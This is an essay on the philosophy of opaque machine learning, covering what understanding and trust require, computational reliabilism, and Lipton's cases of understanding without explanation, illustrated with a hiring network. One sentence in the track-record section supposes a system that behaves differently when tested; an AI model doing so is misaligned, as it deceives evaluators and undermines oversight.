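# Understanding opaque machine learning systems without technical explanation

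## What makes a machine learning system opaque, and what could it mean to understand one?

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples. Its makers specify only how it learns to make predictions, as Beisbart and Räz explain in *Philosophy of science at sea* (2022), a review of the philosophical literature, whereas the programmers of older, rule-based software decide in advance what it will do with any input. Machine learning programs help doctors diagnose skin cancer and help astronomers search for planets around other stars. Many of the most successful ones are opaque, meaning that their users, and often their makers, cannot understand how they work or why they produce a given output.

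People worry most about opacity when a system's output decides something in a person's life, as when a bank's system rejects a credit card application and nobody can say why. Some philosophers hold that people should not trust such a system until they have an explanation of how it works. Others think that a good qualitative grasp of how the system behaves, and of the consequences of using it, can be enough. They disagree partly because "understanding" has several meanings, and the two sides do not always have the same one in mind.

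A hypothetical employer uses a neural network, the most common kind of opaque system, to screen job applicants. The network gives each application a score from 0 to 1, and the employer invites everyone who scores 0.60 or above to an interview. One applicant scores 0.52, is not invited, and asks why.

### From an application to a score

The network that produced her score performs many small calculations. Software first turns the application into a list of numbers, which go to a layer of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total. A common rule passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The next layer does the same with the numbers it receives, and after the last layer the network outputs a single number, 0.52.

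The weights come from training, and nobody picks them by hand. In the usual kind of training, the makers collect past applications together with the scores they regard as correct, run the network on these applications, and measure how far its scores miss. A procedure then shifts every weight slightly in whatever direction shrinks the error. The makers repeat this many times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, summarizes the result: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

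The makers can open a file and read every weight and every other adjustable number in the network, which together are called its parameters. Why, then, can't they read the answer to the applicant's question from those numbers?

A toy network shows the difficulty in miniature. It has one input, years of experience, and two neurons. The first neuron outputs the years minus 2, or zero if that is negative. The second outputs the years minus 6, or zero if that is negative. The score is then

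score = 0.30 + 0.10 × (first neuron) − 0.15 × (second neuron).

An applicant with four years of experience scores 0.50, and one with five years scores 0.60 and gets an interview. An applicant with nine years scores 0.55 and does not. The score rises with experience up to six years and falls after that. Neither weight shows this pattern alone, so one has to work out which neurons are active for which applicants and how their contributions combine. This takes a minute with two neurons, but a large modern network has billions of parameters, and the effect of each one depends on thousands of others.

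Size is one obstacle to understanding a machine learning system. The philosopher Paul Humphreys made this point about computer simulations, which involve more steps than a person could follow in a reasonable time. Beisbart and Räz extend it to neural networks, where it applies both to training and to the computation of a single output from an input.

Even someone with unlimited patience would meet a second obstacle, because the neurons do not match anything she has words for. Researchers have found that a single neuron often responds strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, rather than to just one, such as experience or qualifications. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) gives the example of a neuron in an image network that might respond both to a spiral galaxy with three arms and to light from a nearby star bleeding into the picture.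 A single concept can also be spread over many neurons. Barez and colleagues add that some of the concepts a network uses may have no natural human description.

Observing a network from outside is not enough to understand it, because two networks can give the same outputs on every test while computing them differently. One may use features that remain reliable in new conditions, while the other uses a shortcut that fails in them.

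The makers of a neural network can currently explain only fragments of what it does. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computations a network performs, and their methods now extract millions of candidate features from large models. According to Barez and colleagues, however, an analysis may find one real causal pathway to an output and miss the others, and most methods for tracing such pathways account for only one word or word fragment at a time. They treat these limits as open challenges, not fundamental barriers.

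### Opaque to whom?

Humphreys also gave the definition of opacity that most philosophers start from. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the things she would need to know to explain its result. Zednik stresses in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) that this definition makes opacity relative to an agent. The same system can be opaque to the applicant and clear to an engineer.

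Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who does not know the reasons for an output and whether anyone could find them out. Opacity is "shallow" when the people affected do not know the reasons but the institution could find them out. It is "standard" when the experts do not know them either. It is "deep" when even an expert could not possibly remove it, whatever efforts went into building the system.

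The difference affects what the applicant can reasonably demand. If the employer knows that the network gives lower scores to people with short careers but won't tell her, the opacity is shallow. It comes from the employer's power over her, and disclosure would remove it. But if neither the employer nor the engineers who built the network can explain her score, a duty to disclose achieves little, because nobody has an explanation to disclose.

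The boundary between standard and deep opacity is less firm than the labels suggest. Müller writes that opacity to experts concerns what they can know "even after research", which sounds much like the deep kind. Given the partial successes of mechanistic interpretability, it seems safer to treat opacity to makers as a matter of degree, which research can change. But according to the International AI Safety Report of 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, the behaviour of general-purpose models is often difficult to predict, "even for developers".

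A person may also be able to understand a system in principle but not in practice. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) follows the researcher Jenna Burrell in tying opacity to users as well as to systems. Some users lack the training to examine a system that a specialist could understand, and some systems have too many connections for even a specialist to follow.

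What would reduce opacity depends on the person. Zednik observes that developers typically have the values of a network's parameters, but that many other people need different information. If the employer sent the applicant a complete list of weights, she would know more of the relevant elements than before but would be no closer to knowing why she scored 0.52.

In *Against the opacity, and for a qualitative understanding, of artificially intelligent technologies*, Khalili (2023) defines an AI technology as opaque if its users cannot understand it in circumstances where understanding it matters morally. If opacity is a lack of understanding, it is true by definition that nobody understands an opaque system. Humphreys instead defines opacity as ignorance of some of a system's elements, which leaves open whether a person can understand the system anyway, and philosophers disagree about that.

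### An output, a system, a subject matter

Someone who claims to understand the hiring network may mean that she understands a single output, the score of 0.52. She may mean that she understands the whole system, including how it would treat applications she has never seen. Or she may mean that she has used the network to understand something about the world, such as what makes people good at the job.

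Someone can easily have one of these without the others. A recruiter could know that this applicant was denied an interview because she lacked a certificate, and have no idea how the network treats applicants who trained abroad. The difference is even greater between understanding the system and understanding the phenomenon that people use it to study. In work that Beisbart and Räz discuss, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that our understanding of a phenomenon is often limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence about how the model relates to its target, rather than by the model's opacity. Her main case is a network that identifies melanoma, a skin cancer. She thinks doctors can learn about melanoma from the network while knowing rather little about its internal workings, if they have good evidence connecting what it picks up on to the disease.

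*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) recounts another of Sullivan's examples, which makes the same point with a fully transparent model. The economist Thomas Schelling built a simple model in which residents' preferences about their neighbours produce segregated neighbourhoods. The model shows how segregation could arise, but evidence from real cities is needed to show that it actually arises that way.

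Not everyone accepts Sullivan's view. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks hold that scientific understanding must rest on means that are themselves intelligible, a requirement an opaque network seems unlikely to meet. Her distinction is useful either way. If the employer trained the hiring network on its own recruiters' past choices, the network may have learned the recruiters' preferences. In that case, even a complete explanation of the score of 0.52 would not show what makes a good employee.

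### Explaining, seeing connections, and knowing how

There are different kinds of understanding, as well as different things to understand. *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science* (Stuart, 2025) adopts a division into three kinds.

Explanatory understanding means grasping a correct explanation of why something is so. A driver has it when she knows that her car will not start because she left the lights on overnight.

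Objectual understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject or system depend on one another. For example, a commuter who understands her city's railways in this sense knows how the lines feed each other, which stations matter most, and what will happen on the southern routes if a bridge in the north closes.

Pragmatic understanding is, or is shown by, skill at doing something. A guitarist who understands how to play the guitar has it, whether or not she can put what she knows into words. Stuart also gives the example of an expert who can spot tumours in X-rays. He distinguishes such skills from mere abilities like good eyesight, which is not learned and does not amount to understanding anything.

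Philosophers disagree about how these kinds of understanding relate. Beisbart and Räz report the view that objectual understanding may not require any explanation, though the commuter in the example surely has plenty of explanations. They also note that some philosophers, including de Regt, think explanatory understanding requires both knowing an explanation and having certain abilities, such as anticipating what follows from a theory without working through the full derivation.

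These distinctions affect how people assess opaque models. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) concludes that explanations constructed after training can, under certain conditions, give scientists objectual understanding of an opaque model in a weak sense, but cannot give them explanatory understanding of it.

Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), the field that aims to make the outputs or workings of AI systems understandable to people, do not agree on which kind of understanding to aim for. Among the definitions that Beisbart and Räz collect, one requires a description of a system's internals that humans can understand, and another requires knowledge about relationships that the data contain or that the model has learned. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explicitly places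 interpretability researchers "in the explanation business". Beisbart and Räz suggest that objectual understanding may be the better target because it includes answers to several types of question, not only explanatory ones.

When the applicant asks "why?", she may want to know what caused her score, or whether there was a good reason for it. Müller thinks people who ask "why?" in such settings want a justification in terms of reasons, not just a causal explanation. The two requests overlap, since the applicant can hardly judge whether a reason was good until she knows what it was.

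### Doing without the computation, and doing without the "because"

Suppose the employer replies, "You were rejected because you lack experience." A technical explanation says why a system gave its output in terms of its internal computation. The employer's reply mentions no weights, neurons or layers, so it is not technical, but it is still an explanation. If it is true, an applicant who grasps it has an explanatory, non-technical understanding of a single output.

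The proviso about truth matters because a reason can be familiar and plausible but false. In the toy network, the applicant with nine years of experience scored 0.55 because she had too much experience. An employer who told her that she lacked experience would be giving her a false reason that sounded plausible.

It may be possible to understand a network without having an explanation of what it does. Suppose a recruiter has seen thousands of applications with the scores a network gave them. She can usually tell whether a new application will reach 0.60, but she cannot say why, in either technical or ordinary terms. If she still understands the network, her understanding is non-explanatory. An engineer who has memorised a page of the network's weights has technical knowledge, but it explains nothing to him.

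Khalili argues that the people who use an AI system, or live with its decisions, need a qualitative understanding of its consequences for their lives and can do without the computations. The understanding he describes still includes reasons, which he is happy to call explanations. He thinks job applicants assessed by a hiring system want to know which parts of their CVs raise or lower their chances and whether the system selects the most qualified people fairly. He also imagines a dating app telling a user that a match will not last because the couple disagree about where to live and how many children to have.

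A technical explanation is fairly easy to give up. Most of us drive cars without knowing how the engine works, as Khalili points out. Giving up reasons as well is much harder. An applicant who learns that she lacked experience can dispute the claim or get some. If she learns only that the recruiter could have predicted her score, she doesn't know what to dispute or change.

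## Does trusting an opaque system require an explanation of how it works?

The employer must decide whether to keep using the hiring network when nobody can explain its scores. Hospitals face the same decision about systems that diagnose disease, and they get conflicting advice. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* cites one author who asks how we can trust our lives to "decisions whose pathways are unknown and impenetrable", and another who thinks clinicians can do without an in-depth explanation of each recommendation if they are satisfied that the technology is accurate and reliable.

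This question is hard to answer partly because people use the word "trust" for their attitude to both a good friend and a good ladder.

### Ladders and friends

A painter who climbs a ladder relies on it to hold, without supposing that it wishes her well or owes her anything. If it collapses, she will be disappointed, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed. She might well feel betrayed by a friend who had promised to hold the ladder and wandered off.

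*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical debate, describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". Philosophers disagree about what that factor is, and *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) sets out several proposals. Annette Baier thinks that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill, not just on their dependable habits. Russell Hardin thinks we must also believe that the other person's interests include our own. According to Nickel and Vaesen, I rely on you when I predict that you will do something, and I trust you when I judge that you ought to do it.

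If trust requires goodwill, nobody can properly trust the hiring network. Explaining how the network works would not help, because an explanation would not give it goodwill.

Some philosophers prefer not to reserve trust for agents. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) points out that reserving it for agents limits our ability to distrust other things. Durán and Pozzi note that distrust involves a moral criticism that a mere lack of trust does not. People may want to make that criticism of a hiring system.

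Trust can also be misplaced. Durán and Pozzi recall Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without a medical qualification. Her patients presumably trusted her, but she was not trustworthy. The question here is when it is appropriate to trust an opaque system, not what makes people trust it.

### Baron's argument

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that explainability is not necessary for any kind of trust that suits AI. His paper distinguishes seven kinds of trust, and he discussed several of them in a radio interview, ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), where he sorts them into "strong" and "moderate" kinds. The argument runs roughly as follows:

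1. Strong trust involves believing that the trusted party acts out of goodwill or moral commitment.
2. Nobody can reasonably believe this without understanding why the trusted party acts as it does, so strong trust requires explanation.
3. Current AI systems have no goodwill or moral commitments, so strong trust in them is a mistake.
4. Moderate trust consists of reliance plus something less demanding, such as not constantly questioning what one relies on.
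5. Moderate trust can suit AI, and it does not require explanation, because good evidence of performance is enough.
6. Therefore explanation is not necessary for the kinds of trust that suit AI.

The claim about strong trust is plausible when the trusted party is a person. Suppose you ask a neighbour to look after your cat, and trust her in the strong sense. You then believe that she will do it partly because you are counting on her. This belief is a small explanation of her behaviour, so you can't trust her in this sense without having some explanation.

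Baron thinks it implausible that current AI systems have mental lives sophisticated enough for goodwill, and he considers it unclear whether many animals do. But if somebody built a system capable of goodwill, Baron's premises would make explanation necessary for trusting it in the strong sense.

The case for moderate trust starts from reliance. Without opening a diagnostic system, a hospital can measure how often it is right by comparing its diagnoses with the diseases that patients turn out to have, and can repeat the measurement in other countries. Baron thinks you can rely on a system even if no expert can explain it the way a mechanic can explain a car. He imagines that you find an alien device in a field and that it recommends recipes. Nobody can explain it, even in principle, but over time you discover that it is very good at suggesting dishes you like. He thinks it is perfectly fine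 to rely on the device.

Moderate trust adds little to this. One version is the unquestioning attitude that the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes, in which you rely on something and stop asking whether you should. Baron thinks a long record of good performance can justify this attitude, and that people also adopt it because constant questioning gets in the way of using the thing. Another version is to give a system discretionary authority, meaning that you let it make decisions you would otherwise make yourself, as you might give a lawyer power of attorney. You then expect the system to perform as it should, just as you expect a car under warranty to work as the manufacturer promised. If the car breaks down, you may have a moral complaint against the manufacturer but not the car.

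The meaning of "explainability" shifts slightly in Baron's argument. When he discusses the neighbour, it means understanding why she acts as she does, but when he discusses diagnostic accuracy, it means understanding a system's inner workings. An opponent could object that he has only shown that we can do without a technical explanation, and that we still need reasons in ordinary words. If the alien device example answers any objection, it answers this one, because nobody can explain the device in any words.

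Another critic, Ning Fan, claims that their opacity makes these systems inappropriate objects of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, replies that Baron's case is stronger than Fan thinks. Robertson takes Baron to claim that we can appropriately trust unexplainable systems given "a sound inductive basis", which is an important condition.

Even if Baron is right, explanations may be needed for other purposes. He himself says that they make it easier to rely on a system, and that a person who receives a government debt notice calculated by an AI system needs an explanation that would let her challenge it. Khalili's case for understanding is also moral, and he says it is not mainly about trust.

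### Reliable systems and unexplained medicines

Computational reliabilism offers an account of what makes an inductive basis sound. It holds that a person is justified in believing a computer system's output if the system is reliable and there are good indicators of its reliability. Durán and Formanek developed the view in 2018, and Durán and Jongsma applied it to medicine in 2021. It extends a familiar idea in the theory of knowledge. For example, a child who sees a dog is justified in believing that there is a dog in front of her, because her eyesight is reliable, even though she knows nothing about retinas.

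Nobody can observe reliability directly, so the view needs indicators. Durán and Pozzi list three: the system's technical robustness, its compatibility with computer-based scientific practice, and the social construction of scientific beliefs. For the hiring network, technical robustness might include whether an applicant's score stays the same when she changes the layout of her CV. Compatibility with practice would mean, roughly, that the makers built and tested the network by methods that specialists regard as sound. The social indicator concerns how a community of researchers comes to accept results, for instance after people with no stake in the network have examined and criticised it. These indicators cover more than a count of correct outputs, which might be high because of luck or easy test cases.

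Transparency, the main rival to computational reliabilism, is the attempt to justify belief in an output by revealing how the algorithm works. Reliabilists can reply that people must trust the explanation too. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), which concerns military systems, argues that explanations will not solve the problem unless people trust both the system and its explanations. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Testlin, 2025) goes further, suggesting that trust may have to come before explanation because explanation is sometimes impossible.

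The philosopher Alex London defends opaque systems by comparing them with medicines that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribe such medicines because they have evidence that patients get better, and London thinks they can use a well-tested diagnostic system on the same grounds. *Justifiability and AI* makes a similar argument with paracetamol, which people have used and trusted for decades although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain.

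Doctors may not know exactly how paracetamol works, yet they prescribe it, which is a good reply to anyone who demands a mechanism before trusting a system. The example gives less support to trusting a system on its success rate alone, because doctors also know what dose is safe, that an overdose can destroy the liver, and which patients should take less. A doctor who knew only that the drug helps most people would be dangerous. Paracetamol's chemistry also stays the same from year to year, whereas a developer may retrain a network every few months, and evidence for the old version does not necessarily apply to the new one.

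*AI, Trust, and Teaming* describes a more favourable case, in which a military system is opaque but its users have tested it in a great variety of conditions and it has always functioned as intended. The paper concludes that such a system could satisfy at least three of the four broad categories of trust that Malle and Ullman distinguish. This seems right if the system really has met every relevant condition in testing, but it is difficult to know whether it has.

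### Acting on someone's behalf

Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, thinks that trust requires more than reliability. He starts with the minimal condition that A trusts B to do X only if A has good reason to believe that B is competent at X. A barista who makes your coffee quickly and accurately meets this condition, but you would more naturally say that you rely on her than that you trust her. He therefore adds that A must have good reason to believe that B would act on A's behalf.

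Suppose you give a broker money to invest, and she earns you a decent return and steals nothing. But she put the money into coal, knowing that you are deeply committed to fighting climate change. Von Eschenbach thinks you could justifiably feel betrayed, even though she was competent. How and why she earned the return matter as well as the return itself, and you need some insight into her methods and motives to judge her trustworthy.

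Von Eschenbach argues that opaque systems fail this condition even when they are very reliable. Researchers trained a neural network named Deep Patient on twelve years of medical records from 700,000 patients. It predicted future disease better than simpler algorithms or people, especially diabetes, schizophrenia and cancer, but the researchers could not say how it reached its predictions. They had evidence that the system was competent but, in his view, none that it worked in a way consistent with patients' interests.

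The same worry applies to the hiring network, which might pick good employees partly by rejecting everyone from certain postcodes. An employer that cares about fairness would then be in the same position as the broker's client.

A reliabilist can reply that people can often detect such things from outside. Von Eschenbach's own example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts and probation offices used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly classed black defendants as high-risk much more often than white defendants. People can find such a disparity by comparing predictions with outcomes, without reading the algorithm. As von Eschenbach acknowledges, though, other researchers disputed ProPublica's conclusion about racial bias and raised concerns of their own that were hard to settle without more transparency. Someone testing from outside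 also has to think of the right thing to test.

Von Eschenbach thinks trust requires reasons for the particular decision, but not a technical explanation of the whole system. He compares neural networks with brains, and says that full knowledge of either would not give us the kind of transparency that trust needs. When I ask why someone will safeguard my interests, I want to know her reasons, and a description of her neurons would not help. A patient can trust her doctor without spending years studying disease pathology, as long as she can see that the doctor's decision is competent and serves her interests.

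Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is correct, and that this serves trustworthiness better than transparency does. If a hiring system showed that an applicant lacked a licence legally required for the job, she could see that the rejection was correct, whatever the network had computed. But she still would not know whether the missing licence affected her score.

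Von Eschenbach and Baron both think that relying on a system does not require an explanation, but that trust in the full moral sense does. They also agree that this fuller trust should involve the people around the AI. Baron says that when we consider the designers, sellers and users of an AI system, we can trust them in the strong sense, as we can with any technology. Von Eschenbach recommends that we trust the "socio-technical system", the network of people, institutions and devices in which the AI operates. For example, a patient trusts her doctor, who trusts a technician, who can understand some explanation of the device.

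Von Eschenbach and Baron differ over whether reliance is enough when a decision matters morally. Von Eschenbach sees little need for explanation in low-risk uses, but thinks it would be morally problematic to leave high-stakes decisions to a completely opaque system. Cheon (2025) similarly holds that explicability supports warranted trust among the people who receive algorithmic decisions. Baron would say that these people should trust the institution and merely rely on the machine, but that is sound advice only if the institution deserves their trust. *Before and beyond trust* observes that, in medical AI, asking doubtful people to trust can be counterproductive, because they will avoid depending on someone whose trustworthiness they question.

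### Who answers for the machine?

When a patient trusts a doctor who trusts a technician, someone at the end of the chain seems to need to understand the device. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that much AI-based science has no such person.

Koskinen's argument starts from how scientists work together. A large collaboration produces results that no single member could vouch for, and members often lack the expertise to check one another's work. They therefore have to trust their colleagues to be honest and careful, and to make acceptable choices between competing risks and values. She calls this the "necessary trust view", and reports that philosophers who study scientific knowledge as a collective product largely accept it. She describes this trust as fairly "thick", meaning that it carries moral weight and is appropriate only towards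 agents who can take responsibility for what they do. Scientists also document their work so that others can check it later, and peer review and training reduce the need for trust, although scientists have to trust the reviewers too.

Scientists have long used instruments that most of them do not understand. According to Koskinen, this is acceptable as long as someone understands the instrument, takes responsibility for it and can be trusted. Opaque AI does not meet these conditions. The application cannot take responsibility because it is not an agent, and the people who could take responsibility do not understand how it reaches its results, so scientists have to rely on it blindly.

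She considers three solutions. One could settle for reliability, but this ignores why scientists need trust and not just reliance. One could treat the application as a quasi-agent, but nobody can hold it responsible. Or one could say that the scientist and the application together form an extended agent, for which the scientist answers, but then the scientist would be answering for something she does not understand.

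Earlier in their exchange, Koskinen had required that someone be able to describe the basis of a classification and explain the criteria behind it. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that this standard would rule out human scientists as well, because human thinking is also opaque, and irrelevant features can influence a scientist's judgement without her noticing. Peters imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to amyloid plaques, mentions her training on thousands of scans, and notes that all her previous classifications have been highly accurate. We accept this as a good justification, although neither she nor we can be sure that the plaques actually led her to the diagnosis.

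He thinks AI developers can offer something similar. Tools such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each feature of an input contributed to an output. Developers can check these estimates by hiding the features a tool picks out and seeing whether the model's performance drops, or by comparing the results of several tools. No tool is foolproof, but agreement between them gives some confidence. *Justifiability and AI*, by contrast, claims that explanations added after the fact do not in general contribute much to understanding how a model works.

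Koskinen takes Peters to say that a verified track record is enough, but Peters denies this. He requires developers to ensure that a model is accurate, that experts have validated it, that scientists helped design it and that someone monitors its performance. He also requires explanations of its outputs that are understandable, plausible, consistent and "sufficiently faithful" to its processing. If developers do all this, Peters thinks scientists can trust them, though perhaps less than they trust human researchers. He adds that Koskinen's view would let developers escape responsibility by pleading opacity, even though they chose the training data, designed the tests and could have done more.

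Peters is right that demanding complete transparency would leave science with nobody to trust. His comparison with human minds is less decisive. Koskinen already accepts that researchers' thinking is not fully transparent even to themselves, and says that science copes through institutions that catch and correct errors. We also know far more about the limits of human experts than about those of networks, even if both are equally opaque. A radiologist gets tired, overlooks rare diseases and sees what she expects to see, and a hospital can plan for this because its staff have the same weaknesses. A network may fail on images that no radiologist would find difficult, and the staff will not know to look for the failure.

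### Where a track record runs out

This is also the weak point in the reliabilist case. Suppose the employer tests its network on 1,000 people whose suitability for the job it already knows. Of these, 950 trained in the employer's own country, and the network judges 96 per cent of them correctly. The other 50 trained abroad, and it judges only 20 per cent of them correctly. Its overall accuracy is

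0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.922,

or about 92 per cent, which sounds good. The employer then starts recruiting internationally, and half of the new applicants have trained abroad. If the network does as well with each group as it did before, its accuracy becomes

0.50 × 0.96 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.58.

The network has not changed, and the employer's record of 92 per cent was genuine. But that record came from a different mixture of cases, so it was never the relevant figure for an applicant who trained abroad.

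Breaking the results down by group helps, but small groups provide weak evidence. Suppose the test included 20 people over sixty and the network judged them all correctly. A network that errs on one in ten such people would still get all 20 right about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). In hiring, the employer also rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done. Baron's alien device is an unusually easy case because you taste every dish and a mistake spoils only one dinner. Even so, you would learn nothing from using it about what to cook for a guest with a nut allergy. A record is also worth less as evidence if a system behaves differently when people test it.

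Reliabilists can answer that reliability was always relative to conditions, and that the network is reliable for applicants who trained at home and unreliable for the rest. This is a fair answer, but it raises what epistemologists call the generality problem. Any use of a system fits many descriptions, and the system may be reliable under some and not others. The applicant who scored 0.52 trained at home, changed careers at forty and submitted a two-column CV. A table of past results does not show which of these facts matters. To decide, the employer needs some idea of what the network's accuracy depends on.

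### Knowing when to rely on it

An employer that has this idea knows how the network's performance varies with the kind of applicant, which is a modest piece of objectual understanding. It can know this without knowing about weights or layers, and it may still be unable to say why one applicant scored 0.52. So there is room for a position between demanding a full explanation and settling for bare statistics. On this position, people may rely on an opaque system if they understand it well enough to know where it is reliable.

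Research on how people use AI advice supports the same conclusion. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) argues that people should be able to tell when to follow a system and when to follow their own judgement. Someone who accepts all of a system's advice can do no better than the system, even when she has information it lacks. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* warns that raising people's trust without improving their ability to recognise a system's "reliability boundaries" may create a new risk. This is a reason not to adopt Baron's unquestioning attitude too widely. For example, an employer that has stopped asking whether to rely on the network is unlikely to notice when the applicants change.

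Von Eschenbach discusses the idea that a user may need only the "key details" of a device. A driver who knows that her car will not run without fuel knows why she must fill the tank, even if she does not know how the engine burns fuel. He doubts that this will often help with deep learning, because the details count as reasons for trust mainly when the user can trace them to a source she already knows is reliable, and a network that generates new knowledge may have no such source. The objection is less serious if the key detail is a limit on where the system works. Developers can discover many such limits by testing and tell users about them, as a pharmacist warns a patient about dosage.

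The middle position gives less assurance than a full explanation would. Nobody can test every kind of case, and an engineer who could read the network's computation might find a dangerous shortcut before it harmed anyone. Those who take this position therefore have to keep checking a system after they start using it, and should ask for more evidence when an undiscovered failure would do serious harm. A hospital should ask for more than an employer, for example, because a fatal misdiagnosis is harder to correct than a hiring mistake.

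How people know a system's limits also matters. One recruiter has a printed list that tells her to ignore the network's scores for applicants who trained abroad. Her colleague knows that the network does badly with these applicants because its training examples included very few of them. When someone applies with a qualification that did not exist until last year, the list is no help, but the colleague's knowledge gives her reason to be careful. The colleague has a non-technical explanation. The recruiter with the list may rely on the network appropriately in every case the list covers, but it is hard to say whether she understands the network at all.

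## Can anyone understand something without having an explanation of it?

The recruiter with the printed list knows which scores to ignore, but not why they are unreliable. On a traditional view, understanding why something is so means having an explanation of it, so she does not understand why the network goes wrong. The philosopher Peter Lipton challenged this view in "Understanding without Explanation", published posthumously in 2009. His examples come from astronomy, physics and boxing, and philosophers still disagree about them.

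### Four kinds of knowledge

Lipton identified understanding with the knowledge people gain from an explanation, not with the explanation itself. They may learn what caused something, that it had to happen, that it could have happened, or how it fits with other things. Someone who gets the same knowledge in another way can understand without an explanation. Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, compares explanations to burning lumber, one source of heat among others.

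Lipton was writing about understanding why something is the case, not making the easier point that someone can understand how to sew without being able to explain anything.

Lipton's example for causes is an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Seen from Earth, a planet sometimes seems to stop and move backwards across the sky. Someone who plays with an orrery for a while may come to see why this happens but be unable to put it into words, so she can only use the orrery to show you. Lipton says the same about a scientist who becomes expert at using a complicated machine. Both have learned about causes, but Lipton thinks neither has an explanation, because an explanation has to be explicit.

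Lipton's example for necessity is Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies. Suppose that heavy bodies accelerate faster than light ones, and that a light stone is tied to a heavy one. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. It cannot do both, so acceleration does not depend on mass. Lipton thinks that anyone who follows this argument understands why acceleration must be independent of mass. But the argument only derives a contradiction from denying this fact, so it doesn't explain the fact directly.

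Lipton's best-known example of learning from possibilities is a boxing match between Able and Baker. Baker is the better boxer, but he has agreed to lose on purpose in the tenth round. In the fifth round, Able knocks him out with a lucky uppercut. The deal would have explained Able's win if the fight had reached the tenth round, but it doesn't explain the actual win. Lipton thinks that knowing about the deal still helps a spectator who missed the punch understand why Able won, because it shows that Able would have won anyway.

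Lipton's example of unification comes from Thomas Kuhn's account of how scientists learn. They study model solutions to standard problems, and later recognise that a new problem resembles an old one, often without being able to say how. Lipton thinks they thereby know, by analogy, how different phenomena fit together. *Scientific Understanding* (Elgin, 2010), a review of the collection that contains Lipton's essay, gives a more familiar example: someone who recognises that the moon's orbit and a falling apple are fundamentally the same sort of thing has some understanding of gravity.

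### Two ways to defend explanation

*No Understanding without Explanation* (Strevens, 2013) defends the "simple view" that a person scientifically understands why something happens if and only if she grasps a correct scientific explanation of it.

Grasping an explanation takes more than knowing it. Suppose a reliable teacher tells a student that Newton's laws entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion. The student knows this, but Strevens thinks she doesn't understand Kepler's laws if she can't see how the derivation goes. Understanding also requires the explanation to be correct. Young earth creationists may follow every step of a story in which a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year and find it deeply satisfying, but they don't understand how the canyon formed.

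Strevens distinguishes understanding why from two other things that people call understanding. You understand *that* the cat is on the mat if you are fully aware of the cat, the mat and how they are placed, and this requires no explanation. You understand a theory if you can explain things *with* it, or at least follow such explanations, even if the theory is false. Historians of chemistry understand the phlogiston theory of combustion in this sense, although the chemists who believed it did not understand combustion.

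Khalifa concedes more to Lipton. He grants that the people in Lipton's examples understand something without an explanation, but he argues that explanation is the ideal by which we should judge how much they understand. One reason is that knowing a correct explanation always gives some understanding, whereas the other routes can fail. Take the argument "either the shop is shut or unicorns exist; unicorns do not exist; so the shop is shut". If the shop is shut, both premises are true and the conclusion follows, but nobody learns from this why the shop is shut. (Khalifa's own version concerns particle physics.)

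He also claims that whenever someone understands something without an explanation, there is a reasonably good explanation that would give her everything she already has and more. He tests this on each of Lipton's cases. He claims only to have shifted the burden of proof, not to have proved this in general.

### Knowledge that she cannot put into words

Strevens thinks the woman with the orrery does grasp a correct explanation of the planets' apparent backward motion. In his view, her inability to state it means only that she cannot explain the motion to others.

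Khalifa offers a dilemma. If explaining something requires words, then a person who can describe the mechanism also knows which words refer to which causes. If it does not require words, the woman may already have an explanation. To support the second possibility, he imagines Fred, who is mute and says in sign language that flipping a switch makes an object oscillate. Fred is clearly giving an explanation. Khalifa also imagines Dan, who has no word for "switch" or "oscillator" but can flip the switch to show an audience what it does. He asks what the deep difference is between Fred and Dan.

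The second half of the dilemma is more convincing, since it is hard to believe that learning the word "oscillator" greatly improves anyone's understanding of the oscillator. But if explanations can be wordless, Lipton and Strevens disagree little about this case. Both think the woman understands why the planets seem to move backwards, but they differ over whether to call what she has an explanation.

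Strevens describes an explanation as a set of propositions, but declines to say what grasping a proposition consists in, calling this perhaps the deepest question in philosophy. If people can grasp propositions that they cannot state, a critic may wonder whether anything could count as understanding without explanation. Strevens therefore needs some independent sign that the unspoken explanation is there. The philosopher James Woodward's work suggests one. He holds that an explanation must show what would have happened if things had been different. If the woman can tell what the planets would seem to do if the Earth moved more slowly, and not only remember what the model did last time, she has probably grasped the mechanism.

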